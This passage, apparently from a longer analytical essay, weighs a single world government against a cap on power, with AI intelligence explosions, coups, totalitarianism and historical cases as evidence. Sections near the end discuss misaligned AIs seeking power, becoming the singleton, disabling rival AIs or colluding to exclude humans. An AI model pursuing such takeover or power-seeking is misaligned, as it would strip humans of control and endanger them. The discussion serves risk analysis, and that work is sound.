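Waiting works only if the competition ends. If the ten are still there when the ninety start to spend, the ninety will begin to lose ground, just as they would have at the beginning. To spend safely, they would need an enforceable agreement or secure borders, and the universe would take tens of billions of years to provide such borders. They would also have to remember why they were waiting. After thousands of generations of behaving exactly like agents who care only about growth, they might have become such agents. AI could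 help, since software needn't age or die and people could restore it to an earlier version if its goals drifted. But agents who skipped these precautions might grow a little faster.

Assadi is wary of acting on his own argument. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition is less likely to succeed. Promoting a world government could also raise the risk of worldwide tyranny, so he suggests that promoting coordination among several powers, which a cap leaves possible, may be more promising. Either arrangement would have to last an extraordinarily long time. A world government that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. Selection would then resume among its successors, as it would among capped powers whose agreement lapsed.

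## What a singleton could do and how one might form

People who favour a singleton think that racing, war, the spread of dangerous weapons and value erosion all continue because nobody has the power to stop them. *Singleton*, an online essay about the risks and benefits of a single world government, argues that such a government would reduce the risk of nuclear war, replace nearly 200 national pandemic strategies with one global strategy, and make workable rules for AI and synthetic biology at least conceivable. The essay makes an exception for a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which it treats as an existential risk in itself. It also acknowledges that closer coordination between governments might bring some of the same improvements, so much of the case is for coordination in general, with a singleton as the surest way to get it.

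### Four problems that a singleton could solve

Bostrom lists four problems that may be impossible to solve while many independent agencies exist at the top level. Solving each would take at least one of the two powers in his definition of a singleton: preventing threats to its rule and controlling its domain.

| Problem | What a singleton could do | Power it would use |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races | Stop anyone from building forces that could challenge it | Preventing threats |
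| A wasteful race through space | Decide who may settle where | Control over territory |
| Extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive lead | Keep any group from gaining such a lead, and share out the benefits of new technology | Preventing threats, and taxation |
| Harmful evolutionary paths | Change which traits help people and machines to multiply | Taxation and other control over its domain |

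Even a singleton that cared only about staying in charge would end arms races, because an army strong enough to fight its neighbours might one day turn on the government. That alone would be valuable, since arms races are expensive even when nobody fights. Such a singleton would probably prevent a wasteful race through space too. With no rival to beat to the next star, it would have no reason to burn most of its resources on speed, unless, like Carlsmith's locusts, it wanted speed for its own sake. It would also want to keep control of its colonies, which might otherwise become rivals.

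A selfish singleton would stop anyone else from gaining a decisive lead, but it would keep its wealth and the profits of new technology for itself. It would suppress fast-growing groups that threatened it, but it wouldn't care whether its subjects were conscious or had time for music. It might tolerate terrorists who spread diseases if its rulers were safe in a bunker and no longer needed workers. So a singleton ends rivalry at the top almost by definition, but most of the other benefits people hope for depend on who is in charge.

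The case for a singleton also depends partly on when and how it forms. Bostrom points out that a group with a decisive lead might form a singleton itself, and that singleton would then be the source of the extreme inequality. A singleton that already existed by then could have shared the benefits more fairly.

### Integration, agreement and conquest

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. If the trend continues far enough, only one unit will be left. He expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, but thinks wider use of encryption could make some kinds harder.

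The recent record is more mixed than the long trend. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The European Union has taken over many powers from its members, but Britain left in 2020, and the union still has no army. A common enemy also helped bring about many earlier mergers. The American colonies united against Britain, and the German states completed their union during a war with France. The members of a world government would have no outsiders to unite against, except perhaps a danger such as misaligned AI.

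A catastrophe might push countries to unite, as a common enemy might. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the creation of a singleton by showing what happens without one. However, neither the League nor the UN came close to being a singleton. The League couldn't stop the Second World War, and any of five countries can veto the decisions of the UN Security Council.

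The most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous work on atomic energy, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan was never adopted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles. If the Second World War and the atomic bombings weren't enough to produce agreement, it might take a larger disaster, which could be the one the singleton was supposed to prevent.

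A singleton could form by conquest, without agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a nation racing to superintelligence probably hopes to gain enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. The paper opposes this strategy but raises questions about what it would involve, such as whether propaganda and very skilful persuasion could replace force. It also suggests that a government might be much safer pursuing one specific strategic capability than building a superintelligence and then deciding what to make with it.

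Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a milder version in 2024. The United States would race to stay ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan assumes a lot. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. American leaders would also have to care about a safety regime once they no longer needed anyone's consent.

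A conquest could also begin with a domestic coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that even one person might use AI to seize control of an established democracy, and if that state led the world in AI, that person might come to rule the rest of the world too.

### How an AI project might become a world government

In January 2026 MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar described, in a note for Forethought, a route that would not require anyone to set out to rule the world. It has four steps:

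1. The first project to build AGI manages to align it, meaning that the AGI does what the project intends. The project has to decide who settles the matter when the AGI's written principles are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is its own governing board.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, which also answers to the board. Researchers call this kind of self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion.
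3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless other actors check it quickly.
4. The board decides what happens to the world. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but it could also choose not to.

MacAskill and Hadshar present this as one possibility among several. Bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up, or governments might agree on a coordinated response. The first step might also fail and a misaligned AI might take over, in which case the AI could become the singleton. They consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they label the note as work in progress and give no probability for a world government.

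They think the outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. The faster the explosion, the bigger the lead a head start gives. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, four months behind. If AI abilities, on some measure, double every year, the leader is 26 per cent more capable than the rival. If they double every month, the leader is 16 times as capable.

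Scale is how far the rapid progress goes before it stops. If the monthly doubling ends after three doublings, the leader is never more than eight times ahead, and the rival catches up four months after the leader stops. That might be too little time to disarm anyone. With twenty doublings, the leader would keep its sixteenfold advantage for well over a year, and its abilities would grow a millionfold from start to end.

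Concentration is how far the project can go without relying on outsiders. A project that needs chips from Taiwan, or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, depends on people who could refuse to sell them. A project whose AI improves mainly through better software would depend much less on such suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody can yet rule out an intelligence explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, though they don't claim to know where one would fall on these scales.

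Whether a project could become a world government also depends on what type of organisation runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A state has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips unless it shared its models. A coalition of states would be harder to restrain, since it would be stronger, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer possible opponents outside. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition of democracies, partly because its members could resist one another if one became authoritarian. The project that shares power most widely among its members may therefore be the hardest for outsiders to stop.

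This argument supports the objection in one respect. Abolishing a cap does little good unless a singleton is then likely to form, and a large enough intelligence explosion could make that likely even if no government sought one. A working cap would block the third step, since the project would have to stop growing or share its models once it reached its limit. But without a cap, the world would get whatever singleton the first successful project became, and an advocate of a democratic world republic can't count on that project's board to create one.

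### Herd's case for secure power

Seth Herd argued in 2026 that even one person with secure control of a superintelligence would probably govern well. This view is unusual, and it is relevant to the objection because, if it were true, who wins first would matter much less.

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have usually gone together, but he blames the competition for power more than power itself. Past rulers might be tortured to death along with their families if they lost power, so they had good reason to be suspicious and to strike at possible enemies early. A ruler whose obedient superintelligence made rebellion hopeless would have no such reason. Herd thinks this security would bring out the best in most people and, over time, make them better.

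Such a ruler would also have better information. Advisers have often told rulers what they wanted to hear, sometimes with terrible results. In 1959 a Soviet regional chief promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that production collapsed. Herd expects a superintelligent adviser to be honest unless the ruler asks for flattery. He also expects the ruler to hear plenty of criticism from other people and to ask the AI whether the critics are right. He thinks that after decades or centuries of such conversations, most rulers would come to want roughly what most people want, plus a large share of resources for their own projects.

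A ruler could also be generous while giving up very little. A ruler with machines to do all the work wouldn't need to exploit anyone. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1 per cent of it would be ten times everything the world produces today. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about other people might well give away that much. Herd believes most people wish others more good than harm, and that powerful people are only modestly worse than average.

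He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from one person's lasting control at 90 to 99 per cent. For the individuals most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. These are his personal judgements, and he says that he is very uncertain and that few people have studied what unlimited power would do to anyone. His fairly lenient standard for a good outcome would include a world with compulsory festivals in the ruler's honour. He admits that futures in which the ruler keeps much of all resources might be a moral tragedy compared with the best ones.

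He also doesn't recommend aiming for a dictator if there is an alternative. He would prefer a small, cooperative group controlling one AI, since averaging its members' wishes would dilute the influence of any cruel member. He would like a slowdown or a pause even more, ideally until people have better plans for AGI, but he doesn't expect one.

Herd makes a reasonable case that security removes some motives for cruelty, but a ruler without those motives may still have no wish to improve. One reader replied that comfort often leads to complacency, and that a ruler who could have any entertainment he liked might never reflect on morality. Another pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape a whole culture to be admired. Herd agreed this was a concern, but thought the easiest way to be popular would be to give people what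 they wanted.

A further difficulty is that, before becoming secure, a ruler would have to win the kind of competition that Herd says makes people worse. Herd's conclusion holds only if that damage wears off before the ruler does anything irreversible, such as ordering the AI to protect their current beliefs forever. Herd thinks few rulers would give such an order, because it would limit their own freedom.

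Herd mostly compares a single ruler with a world in which a great many people have AI capable of taking over. He says less about a handful of powers, but he doubts they would stay equal in power for long, because he expects those in the lead to sabotage everyone else's projects. The only exception he finds fairly plausible is the United States and China, since nuclear weapons could deter each from attacking the other. He is describing powers that nothing keeps equal, so his doubt applies less to powers under a cap that everyone obeys.

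### The danger of getting there

People who expect a singleton to form may try to stop it, even if it would govern perfectly. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that countries outside a leading AGI project might steal its models, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack it physically. Rivals could also sabotage the project in the ways Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state can't race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war between great powers, except in three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but the race makes sense only if states do understand this, so a government can't easily rely on their ignorance. The state might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would have to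 be close, and the state might lose it.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of its superintelligence, and then prevent the people in charge of it from overthrowing democracy at home. If the state had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

Other researchers think war is less likely. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons why it might be low. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might fail to destroy a rival's programme, and few leaders would risk nuclear war over research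 that looks harmless. But it also notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might accept that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

Burdette and Demelash also found that states were relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that had AGI first might attack outsiders to make sure they never got it, whereas much of the debate assumes that the danger comes from frightened outsiders. A singleton formed through such an attack would begin with the sort of war it was meant to abolish, which is awkward for its advocates.

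A bid for supremacy could also fail. James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every measure a state might take to protect its nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state could win the race for AI, frighten everyone else and still be unable to disarm them. It would then be dominant without being a singleton. Nobody can test this yet, but the possibility is real, and anyone who raises the objection has to weigh the harm a failed bid would do.

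The risk of creating a singleton can easily exceed the risk that it would behave badly. Let *t* be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe during the transition, and *b* the chance that the singleton turns out terribly if the transition avoids one. The total risk is *t* + (1 − *t*)*b*. If *t* is 20 per cent and *b* is in Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent, the total is between 20.8 and 28 per cent. Even a singleton certain to behave well would leave a 20 per cent risk. Advocates of a singleton therefore have at least as much reason to care about how it forms as about how it would behave.

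Gradual integration probably has the lowest transition risk, because states that join willingly have no reason to attack, but it may take too long given the pace of AI development. Faster routes might become safer if outsiders had less to fear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's projects. But it is hard to reassure a country that it will keep its independence under an agency that could revoke it at any time. This is the commitment problem again, since nobody could enforce earlier promises once the singleton existed.

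Bostrom adds that attempts to prevent a singleton can also be harmful and risky. If one project were already close to a decisive advantage, bombing it might start a nuclear war over an outcome that most people could have accepted. A permanent cap would commit every power to preventing a singleton, however good it was likely to be.

A permanent cap on power would even forbid a peaceful union. Suppose two democracies each held 20 per cent of the world's power under a 30 per cent cap, and both peoples voted to become one country, which would then hold 40 per cent. The other powers would have to make it shrink by a quarter or more, stop the union by force, or let the cap lapse.

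## How a singleton could fail

A singleton that formed without a war could still go wrong later. States go wrong too, but Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, because the entire civilisation would depend on it. Advocates of a singleton have replies, though some are much better than others.

### Who reaches the top

MacAskill told Wiblin that the people who reach the top tend to be worse than average, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao as psychopathic and sadistic. He also agreed that anyone who rises to supreme power has probably passed through some bad filters. Revolution is one such filter, according to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. In it, Bryan Caplan draws on fellow economist Gordon Tullock to argue that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, which makes revolutionary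 dictatorships the worst kind.

The danger depends on how much more likely such people are than others to win absolute power. Suppose one person in a hundred would be a monstrous ruler. If these people are ten times as likely as anyone else to win, the chance that one of them does is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9 per cent. If they are fifty times as likely, it is about 34 per cent. On these figures, Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent for a truly horrible outcome fits a case where such people have only a fairly small advantage.

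Herd thinks the filter is weak. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he disputes the common claim that the most powerful people are the most cruel. A director of an AI company needs ambition and investors, but can reach that position without killing rivals. Even so, taking sole control of a superintelligence requires pushing aside a board, a government and probably some friends, and a scrupulous person is more likely to stop before the end.

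MacAskill also worries that rulers whom nobody can challenge will think less about their values. He says that people tend to reflect when they have to deal with one another, and Wiblin adds that this happens mostly between equals. People who become rich or influential stop hearing the objections that used to improve their ideas. Herd answers that an honest AI would supply the objections. But a ruler can tell an AI to stop, which is harder to do with an equal.

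The history of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly everything their subjects do and think, also fits badly with Herd's view that security makes rulers kinder. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan writes that such states killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He says they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. He also says that Mao faced no serious threat at home, yet the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform the Chinese economy, starved 30 million people.

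Herd could reply that Mao was badly informed, and Caplan agrees that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to pass on bad news. An honest AI adviser might have prevented the famine, but it would not have removed Mao's wish to remake the Chinese people, and might have helped him do it.

Research on less extreme dictatorships suggests that checks on a ruler matter. In 2012 the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military conflicts after the Second World War. Civilian dictatorships whose senior officials could hold the leader to account were no more warlike than democracies. Personalist regimes, in which one person has escaped such control, started conflicts more often. Weeks suggests this is because nobody can restrain these leaders and because the way they rise to power favours people inclined to use force.

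In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tried to isolate the effect of individual leaders by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths was largely a matter of chance. Economic growth tended to shift after an autocrat died, sometimes up and sometimes down, but not after a democratic leader died. A country's future is therefore harder to predict under an unchecked ruler, because more depends on who that ruler is.

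None of these rulers was secure in Herd's sense, since all had foreign rivals and most had to worry about a coup. So the research doesn't refute his claim that unchecked power would improve people, but it doesn't support it either.

Advocates of a singleton can avoid most of this argument by choosing a democratic one, provided it remains democratic. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, if moral variety were the only consideration, the best number of people to share power would be roughly ten thousand to a million. A world republic could easily include that many, while five capped dictatorships would have only five rulers. The danger therefore depends on how many people share power inside each government as well as on how many governments there are.

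### How totalitarian states have ended

Totalitarian rule has not lasted long so far. Hitler's Reich survived for less than thirteen years, though it was supposed to last a thousand. Caplan concludes that this was mostly luck, rather than a sign that such states are bound to collapse.

Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. Caplan sees no sign that Hitler would have lost power at home if he had started fewer wars. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan thinks the new leaders made these changes because they were unwilling to keep accepting the hardship their systems caused, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist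 rule was very secure when millions were starving, and conditions were fairly good when the reforms began.

They had become unwilling largely because they could see how other people lived. Senior officials travelled and noticed that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would also cut itself off from new ideas. Its neighbours would eventually become so much stronger that they could remove its government at little risk.

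A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous.

Caplan thinks new technology could remove the problem of succession too. He suspects that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if doctors could have kept them in perfect health. The real threat to the Soviet regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such sceptics, and drugs might make people more docile. Caplan doesn't worry much about better surveillance of ordinary people, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid.

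Advanced AI could achieve the same thing more directly. A government whose soldiers, police and officials were all obedient machines would have very few posts for a secret sceptic to fill. Its founder could also order the machines to continue after the founder's death.

### Caplan's estimates

Caplan put numbers on all this, while admitting that they involve a good deal of guesswork. He considered the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more:

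| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan thinks the number of countries matters far more than genetic screening. But his figures don't fit well with the rest of his chapter. A 20 per cent chance of the world becoming one country would by itself contribute 0.2 × 25, or 5 per cent, which is his whole overall estimate. So he can't put the chance above 20 per cent. Yet he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, his overall estimate should be more than 12.5 per cent. He may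 be imagining a union in which the members still count as separate countries, but he doesn't say so.

The table also doesn't show that a democratic union would raise the danger 250-fold, because the worlds with only one country include some in which a tyrant conquered all the others. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become. He dismissed the idea that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because he thought modern communications would spread the secret too quickly. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right that an intelligence explosion might give one project a lasting lead, Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent may be too low.

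80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring. It says that a regime trying to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. But a singleton would have no outside powers to resist it, and obedient machines would make its citizens much easier to control.

A better reply is that a cap does not prevent tyranny either. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world and fight for ever. Caplan takes this scenario seriously because officials in each state would see only misery in the other two. Suppose every government has a one-in-four chance of becoming totalitarian, independently of the others. With a singleton, the chance that the whole world becomes totalitarian is 25 per cent. With five equal powers, it is about 0.1 per cent, but there is a 76 per cent chance that at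 least one of them does. On average, a quarter of the world's people live under tyranny in both cases. The advantage of five powers is that there is nearly always a free one for the others to copy or for their people to escape to. But tyranny can spread from one country to another, as it did in Eastern Europe after 1945, so the true chance of all five becoming totalitarian would be higher than 0.1 per cent.

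Caplan aims his warning partly at people who want a world government for safety. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could become the excuse for one. 80,000 Hours adds that totalitarians could capture the institutions that monitor dangerous technology. But Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a singleton for anyone who thinks the dangers of rivalry are very large.

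### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

A government can do enormous harm without being cruel. Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy:

- Other states overtake it, so its mistakes matter less.
- They may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people leave.
- Inventions and discoveries from elsewhere reach it.
- More successful societies give its reformers an example to follow.

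None of these would help the subjects of a bad singleton. Caplan adds that governments treat people better when they risk losing those people and their money to another country. It is also easier to see which policies work when countries try different ones side by side.

China and Europe provide a rough historical test. A single state often ruled China, while no one after the Romans ruled most of Europe for more than a few decades. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) tries to explain this difference and work out its consequences.

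In the model, people live along a line, and raiders can attack from one end or both. An army gets weaker with distance from its capital, and people revolt if too few of them are safe. Without raiders, a single empire needs no army, but two rival states still waste money arming against each other. Severe raids from one side favour an empire, because the state nearest the raiders can't afford to defend itself while also competing with its neighbour. Raids from both sides tend to favour several states, because a single army can't be close to both frontiers.

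In the model, rivalry can also make people safer by accident. An empire protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolt, say 70 per cent. Two rival states must also protect at least 70 per cent, but the armies they keep to fight each other might happen to protect 90 per cent.

Ko and his co-authors tested the first part of the theory with Chinese records from 220 BC to 1839, comparing the number of nomadic attacks in each decade with whether China was united. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, and each additional attack per decade was associated with a rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the long-run probability of unity. An attack tended to break China up at first and unite it later.

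Researchers compared China and Europe to study the effects of unity. In 1750 the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver, and the average Chinese person paid about 12. Europeans also fought one another more often. But China's disasters were worse. Its population fell by about a third during the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth century, and by up to a quarter more when the Mongol dynasty collapsed. After the fall of Rome, Europe's population collapsed on a continental scale only once, during the Black Death. The two regions' populations had been about equally unstable when empires ruled both, and again when both were divided between 400 and 600. China's population became less stable than Europe's only after China reunited and Europe stayed divided.

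Ko and colleagues suggest this is one reason China did not industrialise first. Before people could store most of their knowledge outside their heads, a population collapse could destroy skills that had taken centuries to develop.

This supports Bostrom's point that unity can make failures larger, but it is weak evidence about a singleton. The statistics are mainly about why China united. The claim about unity's effects rests on comparing two regions that also differed in geography, religion, writing and how they chose officials, and on population figures that are partly guesswork. More importantly, China's worst disasters often began with invaders, and a world government would have no neighbours to invade it. In the model, an empire without outside enemies costs less than a group of rivals. Aircraft, missiles and AI also make a distant frontier much easier to defend than it was on horseback.

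China's neighbours were sometimes useful too. When China fell behind Europe in the nineteenth century, foreign armies forced its rulers to notice, and reformers could study Japan and the West. The correction was brutal, but a singleton that fell short of its potential would have no way to find out.

### Civil war and secession

Immanuel Kant hoped for perpetual peace but opposed a world monarchy, preferring a federation of separate states. In 1795 he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a soulless despotism that destroys people's capacity for good and then collapses into anarchy. If he was right, a singleton would produce tyranny and then the wars it was meant to abolish.

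Chinese history gives him some support. A single authority ruled China for 56 per cent of the time from AD 0 to 1800, and unity repeatedly broke down and returned. Ko and his co-authors count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. The Chinese wars were so deadly because whole empires collapsed, or nearly did, and most of the victims died of hunger and disease. One began in 755, when An Lushan, a general commanding large armies on the northern frontier, turned them against the emperor.

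An Lushan's revolt illustrates a general problem with dividing military power. Ko and his colleagues argue that an empire with two equally strong military centres either behaves like two states or splits into two. A singleton therefore needs one dominant force, and whether it fails depends largely on who commands that force.

Advocates of a singleton can reply that AI would solve this problem. Machines needn't be more loyal to their general than to the law, and they could refuse to join a revolt. Bostrom thinks surveillance, mind control and other security technology might make a singleton stable forever. Kant's argument about distance also looks dated, since an official on the far side of the Earth can now receive orders in less than a second.

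However, obedient machines would still need clear instructions about whom to obey. Suppose a world president loses an election, claims fraud and orders the army to stay loyal, while the courts order it to obey the winner. If the machines' instructions clearly favour the courts, the revolt fails at once. If the instructions are ambiguous, or if someone has altered half the machines, the singleton could have a civil war between two machine armies. An error that affected every machine could be even worse, because no other army could stop them.

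People escape bad governments partly by rebelling or breaking away, and many of today's countries began that way. A singleton whose AI worked perfectly could prevent every secession, including justified ones, so solving Kant's problem more completely would make Caplan's worse.

### One misaligned AI or several

The rulers of a singleton might also lose control of their AI, or an AI might itself become the singleton. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that if AI systems seek power for themselves, humans would probably be safer with several such systems than with one. They call the question of how many there will be "the polarity problem."

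In one thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single AI that defeated all the others would then have a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be friendly, and these could speak up for humanity. Even with most AIs unfriendly, humans might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

This is less convincing for small numbers, and a 20 per cent cap guarantees only five powers. Suppose each has one AI, and that these are friendly or unfriendly independently of one another. Whether five are safer than one depends on how many friendly AIs it takes to protect humans:

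| Chance that each AI is friendly | One AI | Five AIs, one friendly AI is enough | Five AIs, three must be friendly | Five AIs, all must be friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99.1% | 59% |

Five AIs are always safer than one if a single friendly AI can protect everyone, and always more dangerous if a single unfriendly AI can kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease. If the majority wins, five are safer only when each is more likely than not to be friendly. But companies train their AIs with similar methods, so the five might well all be friendly or all be unfriendly, and then having more of them would make little difference.

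Unfriendly AIs might also cooperate with one another against humans. A small state can offer its allies votes, bases or minerals, but humans might have nothing that a superintelligence needs. Five unfriendly AIs that could check one another's promises might agree to divide the Earth and leave humans out. They might instead fight, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs. The two tentatively prefer several AIs to one, but they accept that gambling once on a single AI could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

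It is also unclear whether several AIs would continue to coexist. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI tries to disable all the others as soon as it can. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the next AI both appears and prepares a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival that appears 15 days after the first AI has its defence ready on day 18 and survives, but one that appears 60 days after the first AI does not. A working cap would help rivals survive by keeping the leaders close together. It would not help if defences took longer to prepare than attacks, because the first AI could then win even without a head start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defences are fairly likely to take longer, at least while both sides have invested little.

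An advocate of a singleton would say that these arguments start too late. A world government with no rivals could take decades to make its AI safe, or decide never to build one that seeks power. This reply is strong if the government exists before the AI. But on MacAskill and Hadshar's route, the AI creates the government, so the project has to make the AI safe while still racing its rivals.

### Variety inside a singleton

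Bostrom answers that a good singleton could make up for the loss of outside correction by deliberately preserving a range of different societies within it. One region might have high taxes and another low ones, one might ban uploads and another welcome them, and people could move to the one they preferred. Most of his list would then work again inside the singleton. A badly run region would lose people to its neighbours, borrow their inventions and have their success to learn from, and the central government could step in if things became terrible. The regions would not need armies, so they could have much of the benefit of Europe's rivalry without the wars.

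This would improve on a uniform world state, but it would correct only the regions' mistakes. The more the centre decided for every region, the fewer of its mistakes anyone could discover by comparing them. If it wrongly decided that conscious machines had no rights, and enforced that decision everywhere, no region could show what happens when they have rights.

The variety would also need protection from the centre itself. A singleton can, by definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it might see a successful region with different ideas as a threat. A written constitution wouldn't be enough, since whoever controlled the army could ignore it. Regions with armies strong enough to defend their independence would be safe, but then the world would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The remaining possibility is to build the protection into the machines that enforce the law,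 so that they would refuse an order to close a border, silence a region or rewrite their own instructions without the regions' consent. People would need a way to check that the machines would refuse. They would also have to get the instructions right before handing over their weapons, because afterwards nobody could force the centre to change them.

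## How the risks add up when an arrangement is permanent

Much of the danger from a singleton comes at the start, when people write its instructions and hand over their weapons. Capped powers face some danger every year the cap lasts. If the cap never lapses, even a small yearly risk can add up to near-certain disaster.

### A yearly risk against a single gamble

The hazard rate is the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that a capped world has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent. Its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999ᵗ, which is about 90 per cent for a century and 37 per cent for a millennium. Suppose also that a singleton has a 20 per cent chance of being terrible from the start, and that a good one faces no danger afterwards. The singleton's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 80 per cent at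 every date. The capped world has better odds for about 223 years and worse odds after that, so on these numbers the case for a singleton depends on caring about what happens more than two centuries from now.

The result changes if the capped world's hazard rate halves every 50 years. The whole of the future then adds only as much danger as 72 years at today's rate. The capped world has about a 93 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and its chance of survival never falls below the singleton's. Even if the rate halved only every 155 years, the capped world would have an 80 per cent chance, the same as the singleton.

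A good singleton might also go wrong later, through a civil war, a bad successor or a mistake that nobody outside can correct. If its later hazard rate is 0.05 per cent a year, the singleton overtakes the first capped world after about 446 years instead of 223.

| Years | Capped, constant 0.1% | Capped, halving every 50 years | Singleton, no later hazard | Singleton, later hazard 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
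| 100 | 90% | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 500 | 61% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 93% | 80% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 93% | 80% | 0.5% |

A singleton that is only slightly safer than the capped world may not justify the initial risk. The capped world with a constant hazard lasts 1,000 years on average. A singleton with a later annual hazard rate of *h* lasts 0.8/*h* years on average, which is longer only if *h* is below 0.08 per cent.

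A permanent cap also rules out forming a singleton later, an option that a cap with review dates would leave open. If people kept the cap for a century and then formed a singleton just as risky as before, their chance of avoiding both risks would be 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 per cent, which is worse than forming it now. But waiting would be better if they used the century to learn how to cut the singleton's initial risk from 20 per cent to below about 12.

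### The time of perils

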